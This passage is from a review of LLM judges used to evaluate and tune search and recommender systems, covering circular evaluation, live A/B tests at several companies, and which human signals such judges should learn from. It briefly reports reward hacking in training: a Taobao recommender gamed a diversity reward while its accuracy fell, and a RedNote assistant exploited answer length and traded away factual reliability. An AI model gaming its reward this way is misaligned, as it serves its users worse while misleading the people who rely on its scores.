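In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers regrade passages for the same 2019 queries, with two people assigned to each query. The team then scored the new annotators as if they were search systems and concluded that about 0.81 was a reasonable upper limit for NDCG@10 on these queries, given how much people disagree. The best LLM rankers had already reached 0.78 to 0.80.

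Disagreement among human assessors has long limited what search evaluations can measure. NIST's *What is going on here?*, an undated set of slides, cites an estimate by NIST researcher Ellen Voorhees that this disagreement caps precision at 65 per cent when recall is 65 per cent. At that limit, a system finds 65 per cent of the documents an assessor wants, but the assessor would reject about a third of its results.

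A second human assessor would therefore probably have removed much of the human-built ranking's lead over the LLM rankers, but it isn't clear that the order would have reversed, as it did with Gemini. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable because Balog and colleagues' rankings could use only results that BM25 had retrieved. Their experiment shows that LLM judges and LLM rankers agree with each other in ways that the original assessors don't share, but it overstates how much of the disagreement is bias.

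There is better evidence that a judge gives slightly higher scores to rankers from its own model family. Balog and colleagues built two rankers that compared passages in pairs using the same method, one with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other with FLAN-UL2, an older Google model. When scored with people's labels, the two rankers did not differ significantly in either year, and FLAN-UL2 was slightly ahead for 2020, by 0.718 to 0.699. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the Gemini ranker significantly higher in both years.

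In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) also found that general leniency had a much bigger effect than favouritism. They analysed systems from TREC's 2023 round and estimated that using GPT-4's labels instead of people's raised NDCG by 0.207. Systems based on GPT models gained only 0.018 more, which could easily have been due to chance. In mean average precision, their additional gain was 0.032 and statistically significant, but systems that combined GPT with another model, T5, scored slightly lower than expected.

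Two earlier studies found even less evidence of favouritism. *SynDL* (2024) reports that systems based on GPT models didn't rank higher when GPT-4 supplied the labels, and *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found little or no bias when GPT-4 or T5 wrote the test queries. Using a model from the same family as the judge therefore seems to matter much less than sorting results by the judge's own grades, as Clarke and Dietz did.

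Balog and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges prefer text written by LLMs. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades than the originals and no more high ones. Substituting rewritten text in the human-built ranking didn't change its score significantly in either year. The test gave no sign that a publisher could get higher grades just by having Gemini rewrite a page, though it covered only one rewriting model and one judge.

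### The co-adaptation spiral

Dietz argues that circular evaluation can spread through a whole field even if every team acts sensibly. The "co-adaptation spiral" has four steps:

1. Researchers test a judge on existing search systems, find that it agrees well with people, and approve it as an evaluator.
2. Developers discover that adding the judge to their systems improves the results, so many of them do so.
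3. The systems that need evaluating now share the judge's preferences. The original test didn't include systems like these, so the judge's approval no longer applies.
4. Companies and researchers rely on the judge's scores anyway and may adopt inferior systems.

A judge that worked on one group of systems may not work on the next. Retesting it on the old systems wouldn't help, because the systems have changed and the judge hasn't. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of this argument from the University of New Hampshire, adds that the scores will still look good, so the problem can go unnoticed while more teams adopt the judge.

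The first two steps have already happened. UMBRELA went through the first at TREC 2024. Dietz stresses that the improvements in the second step are real, since human grades confirm them, and cites several rankers and report-writing systems that already use the same kind of signal as an LLM judge.

There are also signs of the third step. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranked lists that the organisers gave to teams that didn't want to build their own search system. A 32-billion-parameter LLM had reordered the top 1,000 candidates for each query. People still assessed relevance, grading each passage by how many parts of the question it covered. GPT-4.1 had helped to draft the list of parts, which human annotators then checked and edited. LLMs therefore had some influence on both the results and the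 standard that people used to grade them.

The fourth step is a prediction, and the second step limits how much harm is likely to follow from it. If adding the judge improves most systems, a team that picks the wrong one may still end up with a better product than it had. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, people's scores for the twelve systems with near-perfect judge scores were all between 0.68 and 0.72. A team choosing among those twelve could lose at most 0.04 in people's scores by trusting UMBRELA. The loss could be larger when the choice includes a system designed to please the judge, like the submission that people ranked 28th.

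A stronger judge would reduce the damage but wouldn't make the evaluation independent. The LLM judges in these experiments, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, are well behind the best models of late 2026. If a newer model's grades were closer to people's, sorting by them would probably help users more, and a high score would be less misleading. But a ranker that sorted by those grades would still get a near-perfect score from the same model, however many of them were wrong.

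These studies show the measurement failing when the ranker and evaluator share a judge, but they don't show a product getting worse for its users as a result. In the simulation, the results improved while the judge became less able to compare them. The risk for a product team comes later, when it keeps choosing new versions by a score that no longer separates real improvements from changes that only raise the judge's ratings. None of these experiments followed a system through several rounds of such choices, so they can't show whether small losses would add up.

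## Have live products improved when tuned on LLM judgments?

Several products tuned with the help of LLM judges gained downloads, clicks or sales in live tests, and fewer people needed to search again after using one search assistant. But only two of the tests come close to isolating the judge's contribution, and none shows whether an unaligned judge would have done as well.

All of these are A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the outcomes. They avoid circular evaluation because the result comes from what users do.

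### Apple's App Store

Apple wants its App Store ranker to favour apps that people click on and download, and apps that fit the meaning of the query. Search logs supply plenty of data on clicks and downloads, but human graders had produced few labels for how well an app fits a query.

In February 2026, Christakopoulou and colleagues described using an LLM to produce more labels. They compared three in-house models, each of which took a query and an app's details and assigned one of five labels. The table shows how well the models matched held-out human labels.

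| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, untuned | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.287 |
| 30 billion parameters, untuned | 0.424 | 0.402 | 0.382 |
| 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.800 |

Fine-tuning helped far more than a tenfold increase in model size. Similarly, training Netflix's judge on viewers' choices helped more than improving its prompts. The small model probably learned, in part, Apple's own grading habits, which are hard to convey in a prompt.

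The fine-tuned model then generated millions of labels in several languages, and the team added them to the ranker's existing training data. The same query and app could appear twice, once with a label based on clicks and downloads and once with a label for how well the app fitted the query.

Offline results improved slightly. NDCG@3 rose from 0.803 to 0.805 when measured against human labels that weren't used to build the judge, and from 0.479 to 0.484 when measured against clicks and downloads. The second gain is more reassuring, because a ranker that had only learned the judge's quirks wouldn't be expected to get better at predicting what people download. However, the team couldn't improve both scores further by changing the share of LLM labels in the mix; they could only trade one against the other.

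In a worldwide A/B test, the new ranker raised the conversion rate (the share of search sessions with at least one download) by 0.24 per cent. If 400 of every 1,000 sessions had led to a download before, about 401 would now. The gain was statistically significant and appeared in 89 per cent of Apple's storefronts. It was largest for rare queries, where clicks are scarcest.

This is good evidence that labels from a well-aligned judge can improve a mature product, since the two rankers differed only in whether they had learned from those labels. But Apple didn't train a ranker on the untuned 30-billion-parameter model's labels, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain depended on alignment. The untuned model's labels might have made search worse, or millions of them might have helped nearly as much if their errors were mostly random.

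Downloads also don't measure satisfaction, because someone who downloads an app, finds that it does the wrong thing and deletes it still counts as a success.

### Shopping on Taobao

*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes the first version of RecGPT, a recommender on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. Like RecGPT-V2, it uses LLMs to predict product tags and write explanations, and another LLM infers each shopper's interests. The judge, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3, filters the other models' outputs rather than grading the final ranking, and the outputs that pass become training examples. An explanation passes if it is relevant, factual, clear and safe.

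Fine-tuning the judge on human grades made it agree with human graders much more often. Its accuracy rose from 57 to 90 per cent for explanations, from 68 to 77 per cent for interests and from 87 to 93 per cent for tags. Before fine-tuning, the judge had been very lenient about interests, and human graders rejected about a third of those it approved. At each major update, experts grade a new sample of outputs, and the team retrains the judge if it has become less accurate.

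The report doesn't describe any reward hacking, which is less likely when a judge only filters examples.

In June 2025, Taobao shoppers who got RecGPT viewed 9.5 per cent more product pages than those with the existing recommender. Their click-through rate was 6.3 per cent higher, and they spent 4.8 per cent longer on recommended items. These are large gains, but RecGPT also changed how Taobao finds products and added new explanations, so they are weak evidence of the judge's effect. The published figures also cover only four days of a planned month-long test, and novelty could explain part of the effect.

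The team also had human evaluators review recommendations for 500 users, looking for obvious repetition. They found it in 36.2 per cent of cases with RecGPT and 37.1 per cent with the old system, a very modest improvement.

The next version, described in *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* in December 2025, went further and used the judge as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. The team first added up four rewards for product tags: accuracy, the judge-based score, diversity and length. Late in training, the model gained reward by making its tags more varied while their accuracy fell. The share of cases in which the top 30 tags matched something the user later interacted with fell from 29.2 per cent before reinforcement learning to 27.4 per cent after it. Rewarding accuracy only when the other scores passed a threshold raised the share to 32.6 per cent.

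The model had exploited a formula that measured how different the tags were from each other. It hadn't exploited the LLM's judgment, so aligning the judge better wouldn't have prevented this, but limiting the reward for diversity did.

The explanations test tuning on a judge more directly, because the judge-based score was the main reward for them. The judge was only about 70 per cent accurate at identifying the best explanations. Even so, the share of explanations that human graders accepted rose from 36.0 per cent with the first version of RecGPT to 40.7 per cent with the second. Some of that improvement probably came from a new prompting method introduced at the same time.

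In a two-week test against the first version, RecGPT-V2 raised click-through by 3.0 per cent in product listings and 1.5 per cent in the main feed. (The report's conclusion gives a higher figure, 4.7 per cent.) The share of users still active after 30 days rose by just 0.05 per cent. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the third version raised click-through by a further 1.0 per cent over the second, and sales value by 4.0 per cent.

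Three generations of live gains would rule out gradual harm from repeated tuning on a judge only if the judge had driven those gains. But the third version's main changes were a lasting memory of each shopper, a more precise way for the LLM to refer to products, and a compressed form of reasoning.

### Advertising on WeChat

*S-GRec*, from Tencent, tuned the recommender itself on a judge's grades. The recommender selects adverts for WeChat Channels, the video feed in Tencent's messaging app. The judge is based on Qwen3-4B and gives each advert four grades: how well it fits the user's long-term interests, how well it fits their emerging interests, how new it is to them, and how well it suits the time and place. The judge then weights the four grades differently for each user.

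The team trained it on about 20,000 sets of grades and 40,000 comparisons that people had checked. It gave the same grade as a person 40 per cent of the time before training and 87 per cent afterwards.

Expected advertising revenue restrains the judge. For each user, the system generates a group of candidate adverts and calculates how far each one is above or below the group's average, on revenue and on the judge's score. These differences are called advantages. The two are combined as follows:

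combined advantage = revenue advantage + λ × judge's advantage

If the two advantages have opposite signs, λ is 0 and the judge has no influence. Otherwise, λ is the smaller advantage divided by the larger, ignoring signs. Suppose an advert has a revenue advantage of 1.0. A judge's advantage of 0.5 gives a λ of 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the total. A judge's advantage of 2.0 also gives a λ of 0.5 but adds 1.0, which is the most the judge can add when the revenue advantage is 1.0.

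The team tested simpler methods offline on Amazon shopping data, using the product each person bought next in place of revenue. The table shows how often that product appeared in the top ten recommendations.

| How training used the judge's score | Office products | Industrial products |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.163 | 0.159 |
| Added directly to the other reward | 0.090 | 0.059 |
| Put on the same scale, then added | 0.152 | 0.135 |
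| Limited in size, but counted even when the two disagreed | 0.169 | 0.159 |
| Limited in size, and counted only when the two agreed | 0.169 | 0.163 |

The same judge could therefore improve the recommender slightly or ruin it, depending on how much influence it had. This looks like drift, but *S-GRec* doesn't report the judge's scores for the version that collapsed, so we can't confirm that they rose as the recommendations got worse. The judge was also trained on WeChat adverts, so it may have been less reliable on Amazon products.

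In the live advertising system, the judge and the revenue signal pointed in the same direction only 49.8 per cent of the time, about as often as two unrelated signals would. The rule therefore discards roughly half of the judge's input. This protects revenue but not necessarily users. If the judge favours an advert that someone would enjoy but that earns Tencent less than the alternatives, the rule discards that input.

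Users nevertheless seem to have benefited. In an A/B test on 5 per cent of advertising traffic, sales value rose by 1.19 per cent and click-through by 1.16 per cent, while the rate at which people marked adverts as disliked fell by 2.02 per cent. The fall in dislikes is the most useful result because it reflects what people said they didn't want. The test compared the new system with Tencent's existing one, which may have differed in other ways besides the judge.

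As at Apple, the judge seemed to help most where past behaviour was least informative. On the office products, adding the judge raised the hit rate in the top five by 1.6 per cent for products a person had bought before, and by 5.5 per cent for products from categories they had never bought from.

### A search assistant on RedNote

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant for RedNote, a Chinese social platform. The assistant reads search results and writes a reply. They used reinforcement learning, and judges built on DeepSeek-R1 supplied most of the reward.

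The reward multiplies two scores. One covers the basic requirements that the answer be factual, consistent and properly formatted. The other covers usefulness, including whether the response gives the answer first, draws on good evidence and avoids repetition. Because the scores are multiplied, an assistant can't fully make up for invented facts by being more helpful.

This restraint is only partial, however. The basic requirements are nine separate checks, combined using a geometric mean with a small adjustment so that a single zero doesn't reduce the combined score to zero. If all nine count equally, an answer that completely fails one check and passes the rest still keeps about 60 per cent of its reward.

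Wu and colleagues had experts repeatedly check and correct the judges. The finished reward system ranked two answers in the same order as people did about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for a single trained judge that gave overall scores.

They report some reward hacking with other training methods. DPO tended to exploit easy patterns such as answer length. When they used a weighted sum of the scores instead of multiplying the two parts, the model sometimes gave up factual reliability for small gains in usefulness. That problem was visible only during training. The final weighted-sum version scored higher than the starting model on every group of checks, including factual accuracy, and the multiplied version scored higher still on most of them.

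These scores come from the same judges that supplied the reward, so using them as evidence of improvement is circular. Two other tests are more convincing. In a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, human experts preferred the multiplied version's answers. In a live test in 2026, with 10 per cent of traffic in each group, the share of sessions in which people spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03 per cent, and immediate repeat searches fell by 2.81 per cent. A daily human audit found that serious errors remained very rare.

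The control group used the model that reinforcement learning started from, so the test isolates the effect of tuning on the judges fairly well. The measures are weaker, since five seconds is a low threshold and people may stop searching because they have given up. But fewer people scrolled straight past the answer, which makes it more likely that the answers really improved.

### Choosing what to test at Amazon

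In *SAER*, Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues (2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a judge at Amazon to help engineers decide which changes to test live. The judge reads a customer's purchases from the past six months and their recent searches and clicks, then grades a list of ten recommended products as a good, partial or poor match. It also compares lists from two algorithms twice, reversing their order the second time, and records a tie if its answer changes.

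Liu and colleagues compared two algorithms for recommending beauty products. One recommended items that other customers often bought together, and the other recommended items with similar descriptions. Across 200 customers, Claude preferred the "bought together" list for 51.5 per cent and the "similar items" list for 33.0 per cent, with ties for the rest. The "bought together" list also won a four-week A/B test with more than 10 million impressions, with a click-through rate of 0.619 per cent against 0.523 per cent.

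The judge's preference matched the result of one A/B test, and a random guess would have matched it half the time. Liu and colleagues say this can't show that the judge can predict live results in general. The two algorithms were also very different, while a team tuning a recommender usually has to choose between close variants.

Claude agreed fairly well with two experienced developers who graded the same lists. Its weighted kappa with their combined verdict was 0.58, compared with only 0.38 between the two developers. But Claude was more lenient towards the "similar items" algorithm, rating 10.5 per cent of its lists a poor match, compared with about 18 per cent for the developers. Liu and colleagues think Claude rewards the relevance of each item and overlooks a lack of variety.

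This bias didn't change the winner in a single comparison. It could matter more if a team used the judge to choose between dozens of variants, since lists full of near-duplicates would have an advantage every time. Such repeated use is tempting because the whole evaluation took about 30 minutes and cost $28.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured what alignment contributes. That would require training the same ranker twice, once on an aligned judge's labels and once on an unaligned judge's, and testing both versions on users.

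The closest evidence comes from Taobao. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) trained a shopping assistant with each of two judges, keeping the starting model, tasks and amount of training the same. One judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, calibrated by experts, and the other was E-GenRM, a 27-billion-parameter model trained largely on what Taobao's shoppers went on to do. A separate in-house model then scored the results.

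| Training method | Judge | Product suitability | Response quality | Personal fit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.693 | 0.781 | 0.486 | 0.653 |
| Reinforcement learning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.759 | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.715 |
| Reinforcement learning | E-GenRM | 0.777 | 0.879 | 0.529 | 0.728 |
| DPO | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.760 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.686 |
| DPO | E-GenRM | 0.747 | 0.864 | 0.505 | 0.705 |

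Tuning the assistant on either judge improved it much more than switching from one judge to the other did. But both judges had already been aligned with people in some way, so the small difference between their results is weak evidence of what would happen with an unaligned judge. The scores also came from another model, not from shoppers.

Sun and colleagues ran a 14-day live test in which the E-GenRM version raised user satisfaction by 2.33 percentage points over a control. They did not compare it with the version trained on Gemini's judgments. The assistant's slowest responses also became about 18 per cent faster, which may have pleased users regardless of what the assistant learned from the judge's output.

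In a similar comparison in the RedNote study, the assistant trained on the less accurate single judge scored 0.934 on factual accuracy, while the one trained on the full reward system scored 0.984. However, the scores came from the full reward system, which gave the assistant trained on it an advantage. The less accurate judge had also learned from expert labels, so it was at least partly aligned.

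RecGPT-V2 compared two reward models trained on the same kind of judgments. One learned to score each output separately, while the other learned to rank better outputs above worse ones. Human graders accepted 37.6 per cent of the explanations produced with the first and 40.7 per cent of those produced with the second. This is a small piece of evidence that a reward that better preserves the order of good and bad outputs can improve quality as people see it. Both rewards came from a judge trained on human labels, though, so the comparison isn't a test of alignment either.

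Apple could have run the missing experiment with the models it already had, by training a second ranker on the untuned model's labels. If 40 per cent of searches end in a download, reliably detecting a difference of 0.24 per cent would take roughly four million searches in each group, and detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many. A very large company could run such a test, but most could not. Another reason not to run it is that half of the people in the test might get worse results, from a ranker trained on labels from a judge that the team already knows to be inaccurate.

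None of these studies reports a live test in which the judge's scores rose while users' behaviour stayed flat or got worse. That is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Companies mostly write about systems they have launched, and they usually launch a system because its live test went well. The clearest failures in these studies, such as the collapse of S-GRec's hit rate, happened offline, where the teams could fix them before they affected users.

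## Which human preferences should count?

A person's own considered opinion is usually the best evidence of whether a result or recommendation served them. Few people give one, so teams also have to learn from behaviour such as clicks and plays, which partly reflects where an item appeared or how well it attracted attention. When a team aligns an LLM judge with any of these signals, the judge learns the signal's faults along with its useful information.

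### Five signals

Suppose someone searches a video app for help with a dripping tap, notices a clip of a plumbing disaster and watches it to the end. Both an assessor and the person who searched would grade the clip irrelevant to the query, but the app would log a complete view. The person might say in a survey that they were satisfied with the video, yet go elsewhere for repair advice next time. All of these records would be accurate, but a ranker would treat the clip differently depending on which one it was trained on.

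| Signal | What it captures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained assessors' labels | How well an item fits a stated need | What the person really wanted | Wages |
| Labels from the person with the need | Whether the item met that need | People who won't stop to give labels | Recruiting and interrupting people |
| Clicks and plays | What people chose from what they saw | Items they never saw, and regret | Very little |
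| Satisfaction surveys | What people thought of an item soon afterwards | People who don't answer | Interrupting people |
| Long-term outcomes | Whether people come back, or are better off | Which item made the difference | Time and very large tests |

Assessors' labels remain useful alongside live tests. *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), from the online marketplace Allegro, explains that A/B tests show whether a change moved the company's business targets but don't directly measure how relevant each result was. Labels from the person who searched don't rely on an assessor guessing what that person wanted, which made Bing's searcher ratings a good test of GPT-4.

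Clicks and plays are easy to collect because, as *BPR* (2012) points out, systems log them automatically and users don't have to state their preferences. But people tend to look at the top of a list first, which causes position bias. Suppose 60 per cent of searchers look at the first result, 20 per cent look at the fifth, and half of those who look at either one click on it. The first result gets three times as many clicks, although people who saw the two results liked them equally. Exposure bias is more extreme, since nobody can click on an item that the system never showed. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering and Ranking* (2020) warns that feedback inferred from engagement may therefore not represent items that received no engagement.

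Surveys ask people directly, but very few reply. Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2 per cent of those, which yields less than one answer for every 10,000 views. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the results will also be biased. A company can give more weight to answers from groups that rarely reply, but this only corrects for differences it has recorded, such as age or country, and not for unrecorded ones, such as being in a bad mood.

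Long-term outcomes come closest to what a product is for, but they are hard to trace to a particular recommendation. Someone may open an app again tomorrow because of one video out of fifty, or because a friend sent a message.

### When people choose what they don't want

People don't always choose what they want, which makes clicks and plays a less reliable guide to their preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this behaviour mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

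In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and four numbers determine how a session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- *W* is what the person would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue regardless, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

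The considered self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the person keeps watching for as long as the impulsive self is tempted. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one wastes time worth *W*. So:

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects to end up worse off. The table shows what happens when *v* is 1.2 and *W* is 1.

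| Content | *q* | *p* | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.917 | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.66 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 12 can't tell from that increase whether it has improved the app or brought its users close to quitting. In the last row, engagement collapses without warning because people who expect to watch too much stop opening the app.

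A video that is hard to turn off may also be worth watching. Suppose *v* also rises steadily with *p*, from 1.2 when *p* is 0 towards 1.6 as *p* approaches 1. Net benefit then increases from 2 to 3 as sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11, but falls to zero at about 15. Engagement is therefore a good target only for the first part of that range.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to benefit its users, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. They also assume that users' considered preferences are their real ones, a value judgment that some people would dispute. Their model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but only studies of real users can show how often they do.

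### Twitter's ranking in 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking chose for 806 US users in February 2023 with what those users said they wanted. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by the ranking, which predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together in random order, described the emotions in each tweet, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Twitter has since become X and its ranking has changed, so the results describe the earlier system.

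The table shows how the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see similar tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
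| Wanting to see similar tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. But judged by what people said they wanted, the ranking was barely better overall and worse for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated ranking the roughly 20 tweets available for each person by stated preference. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but largely because the ranking removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore introduce its own bias. But with so few tweets to choose from, the simulation couldn't show whether people would have welcomed polite tweets from the other side.

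The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets one by one is very different from scrolling past them. The audit also covered only one point in time.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment from the summer of 2023, in which 4,965 people used either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. It also moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Some people began following conservative activists, and users tended to keep following such accounts after switching the algorithm off. This makes it harder to learn preferences from behaviour, because the ranker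 has helped to form the behaviour it learns from.

### What a judge learns from clicks

A judge trained to predict engagement on Twitter in 2023 would probably have learned to give angry political tweets high grades. It would then have passed a test on engagement data held back from training. That test could not have revealed that people didn't want those tweets, because the test data would have had the same fault as the training data.

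The Netflix judge, which learned from plays and skips, has the same limitation. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts whether someone will start a film, and people sometimes regret the films they start. Plays may still be closer to considered preferences than engagement with political tweets is, because choosing a film for the evening takes more thought than lingering over an insult. A team could find out by asking a sample of viewers the next day whether they were glad they had watched.

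Clicks also depend on where an item appears. If a judge trained on clicks isn't given each item's position, it may attribute the extra clicks on top results to whatever those results have in common, such as a famous brand. A ranker can learn this systematic error and place famous brands higher, where they collect more clicks. The next round of training data then seems to confirm that people prefer them.

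### The case for trusting behaviour

There is a good case that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than their stated opinions. Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so they can say they want more documentaries and never watch one. Buying something costs money, and watching something takes time. Behavioural data also comes from everyone who uses a product, including the great majority who ignore surveys.

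Careful analysis of behaviour can reveal more about what people want than simple click counts do. *Query Chains*, an early example, used the fact that people often rephrase a search several times before finding what they need. A click at the end of such a chain is also evidence about what the person meant by the first query. Radlinski and Joachims compared the preferences they inferred this way with explicit relevance judgments in a controlled user study. They then trained a working search engine on these preferences, and it ranked results better than a version that ignored the chains.

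Kleinberg and colleagues' model also supports using behaviour as evidence of preference in some settings. When nothing tempts the impulsive self, choosing content that keeps people longer also makes them better off. This probably applies to someone who spends a week comparing washing machines, but probably not to someone whose next video starts automatically.

Behaviour is a weaker guide to preferences than the argument from honesty implies, because people can choose only from what a system shows them. Replying to one of two angry tweets reveals little about whether the person wanted to see either. The argument also gives all behaviour equal weight, though some actions involve much more thought than others. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so coming back is better evidence of benefit than staying longer. That advantage would shrink if people came back mainly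 out of habit.

### Rankings trained on surveys

A company can use a small number of survey answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey for short videos that asks people in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who gets the survey and who replies, then trains a small model to predict them. The model uses the main ranker's existing predictions, such as whether someone will like or share a video. Meta then gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and moves those with low scores down.

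Meta had previously inferred people's interests using simple rules. When those rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. The survey-trained model raised that to 63.2 per cent. It also found 66.1 per cent of the videos that did match, up from 45.4 per cent.

In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. This is encouraging evidence that stated interest and engagement can improve together. Meta had trained the model on the same kind of survey, which makes the rise in ratings somewhat less impressive, but the answers still came from viewers rather than from the model.

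Kuaishou asks viewers a different question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Because answers are rare, Li and colleagues gave them a separate set of parameters in the ranker, which stops the far more numerous clicks and viewing times from outweighing them. In a week-long test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

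Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so it misses some of the strongest dislikes, from people who swipe away at once. The researchers also checked the answers against behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. This shows that the answers aren't random, but it can't show that they are more accurate than behaviour.

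The wording of the question matters too. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions about recommended videos on a large social media platform: whether the video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They collected between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each question across 18 countries, then tried to predict who would come back the next day.

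| Information used | Accuracy, all users | ROC-AUC, all users | ROC-AUC, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus matching interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Plus worth their time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning helped significantly. This doesn't show that it measures satisfaction best, because it asks people to predict the same behaviour the researchers were trying to predict. A video can be worth someone's time even if they don't come back the next day. The interests question added little here but seems to have been useful for Reels.

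When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted intention to return in the ranking, a 14-day test showed fewer "not interested" responses and a very small increase in sessions per user. They acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test can't establish whether people benefit in the long run.

None of these three systems used an LLM judge, but a team could use the same kind of answers to align one, and the resulting judge would differ depending on which question was asked.

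### Trust, variety and explanations

People also care about things that a relevance grade leaves out. Researchers who study how people experience recommenders have long used questionnaires about qualities such as trust, variety, control and whether people understand why they got a recommendation. ResQue, a standard questionnaire, has 32 items, and a later version, CRS-Que, adds questions about conversation.

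In *What Are We Optimizing For?* (2024), Sun, Wu and colleagues asked such questions of 445 active users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by academics. In the spring of 2023, each person reviewed four lists of 12 films, three from neural networks and one from an older method called SVD. SVD scored 3.50 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.12 for BERT4Rec, one of the neural networks. BERT4Rec scored highest on a diversity formula, but people rated the variety in its lists at 3.66, compared with 3.96 for SVD's. The formula and the survey used different sets of ratings, so the comparison is loose. Still, optimising the formula might have reduced the variety that people noticed.

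Only 14 per cent of those who received the survey replied, and they were volunteers who often used MovieLens. Even these enthusiasts disagreed in their comments. One wanted to know why an unusual film was on the list, another trusted the site because its choices were hard to trace, and a third didn't care how it chose films.

Evaluations described as "human-centred" don't always use ratings from users. *HELM* (Mehta, 2026) proposes what its title calls a human-centred evaluation framework for recommenders built on LLMs. It scores them on five qualities: understanding of intent, explanations, natural conversation, trust, and fairness and diversity. Twelve experts in film, books or food rated scripted scenarios with invented users. Nobody rated recommendations made for themselves, so *HELM* offers trained assessors' labels on a wider range of questions. Mehta reports high agreement between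 raters, but the evidence for it is thin. Each expert rated 70 to 80 scenarios, which gives at most 960 ratings for 847 scenarios, so most scenarios can have had only one rater.

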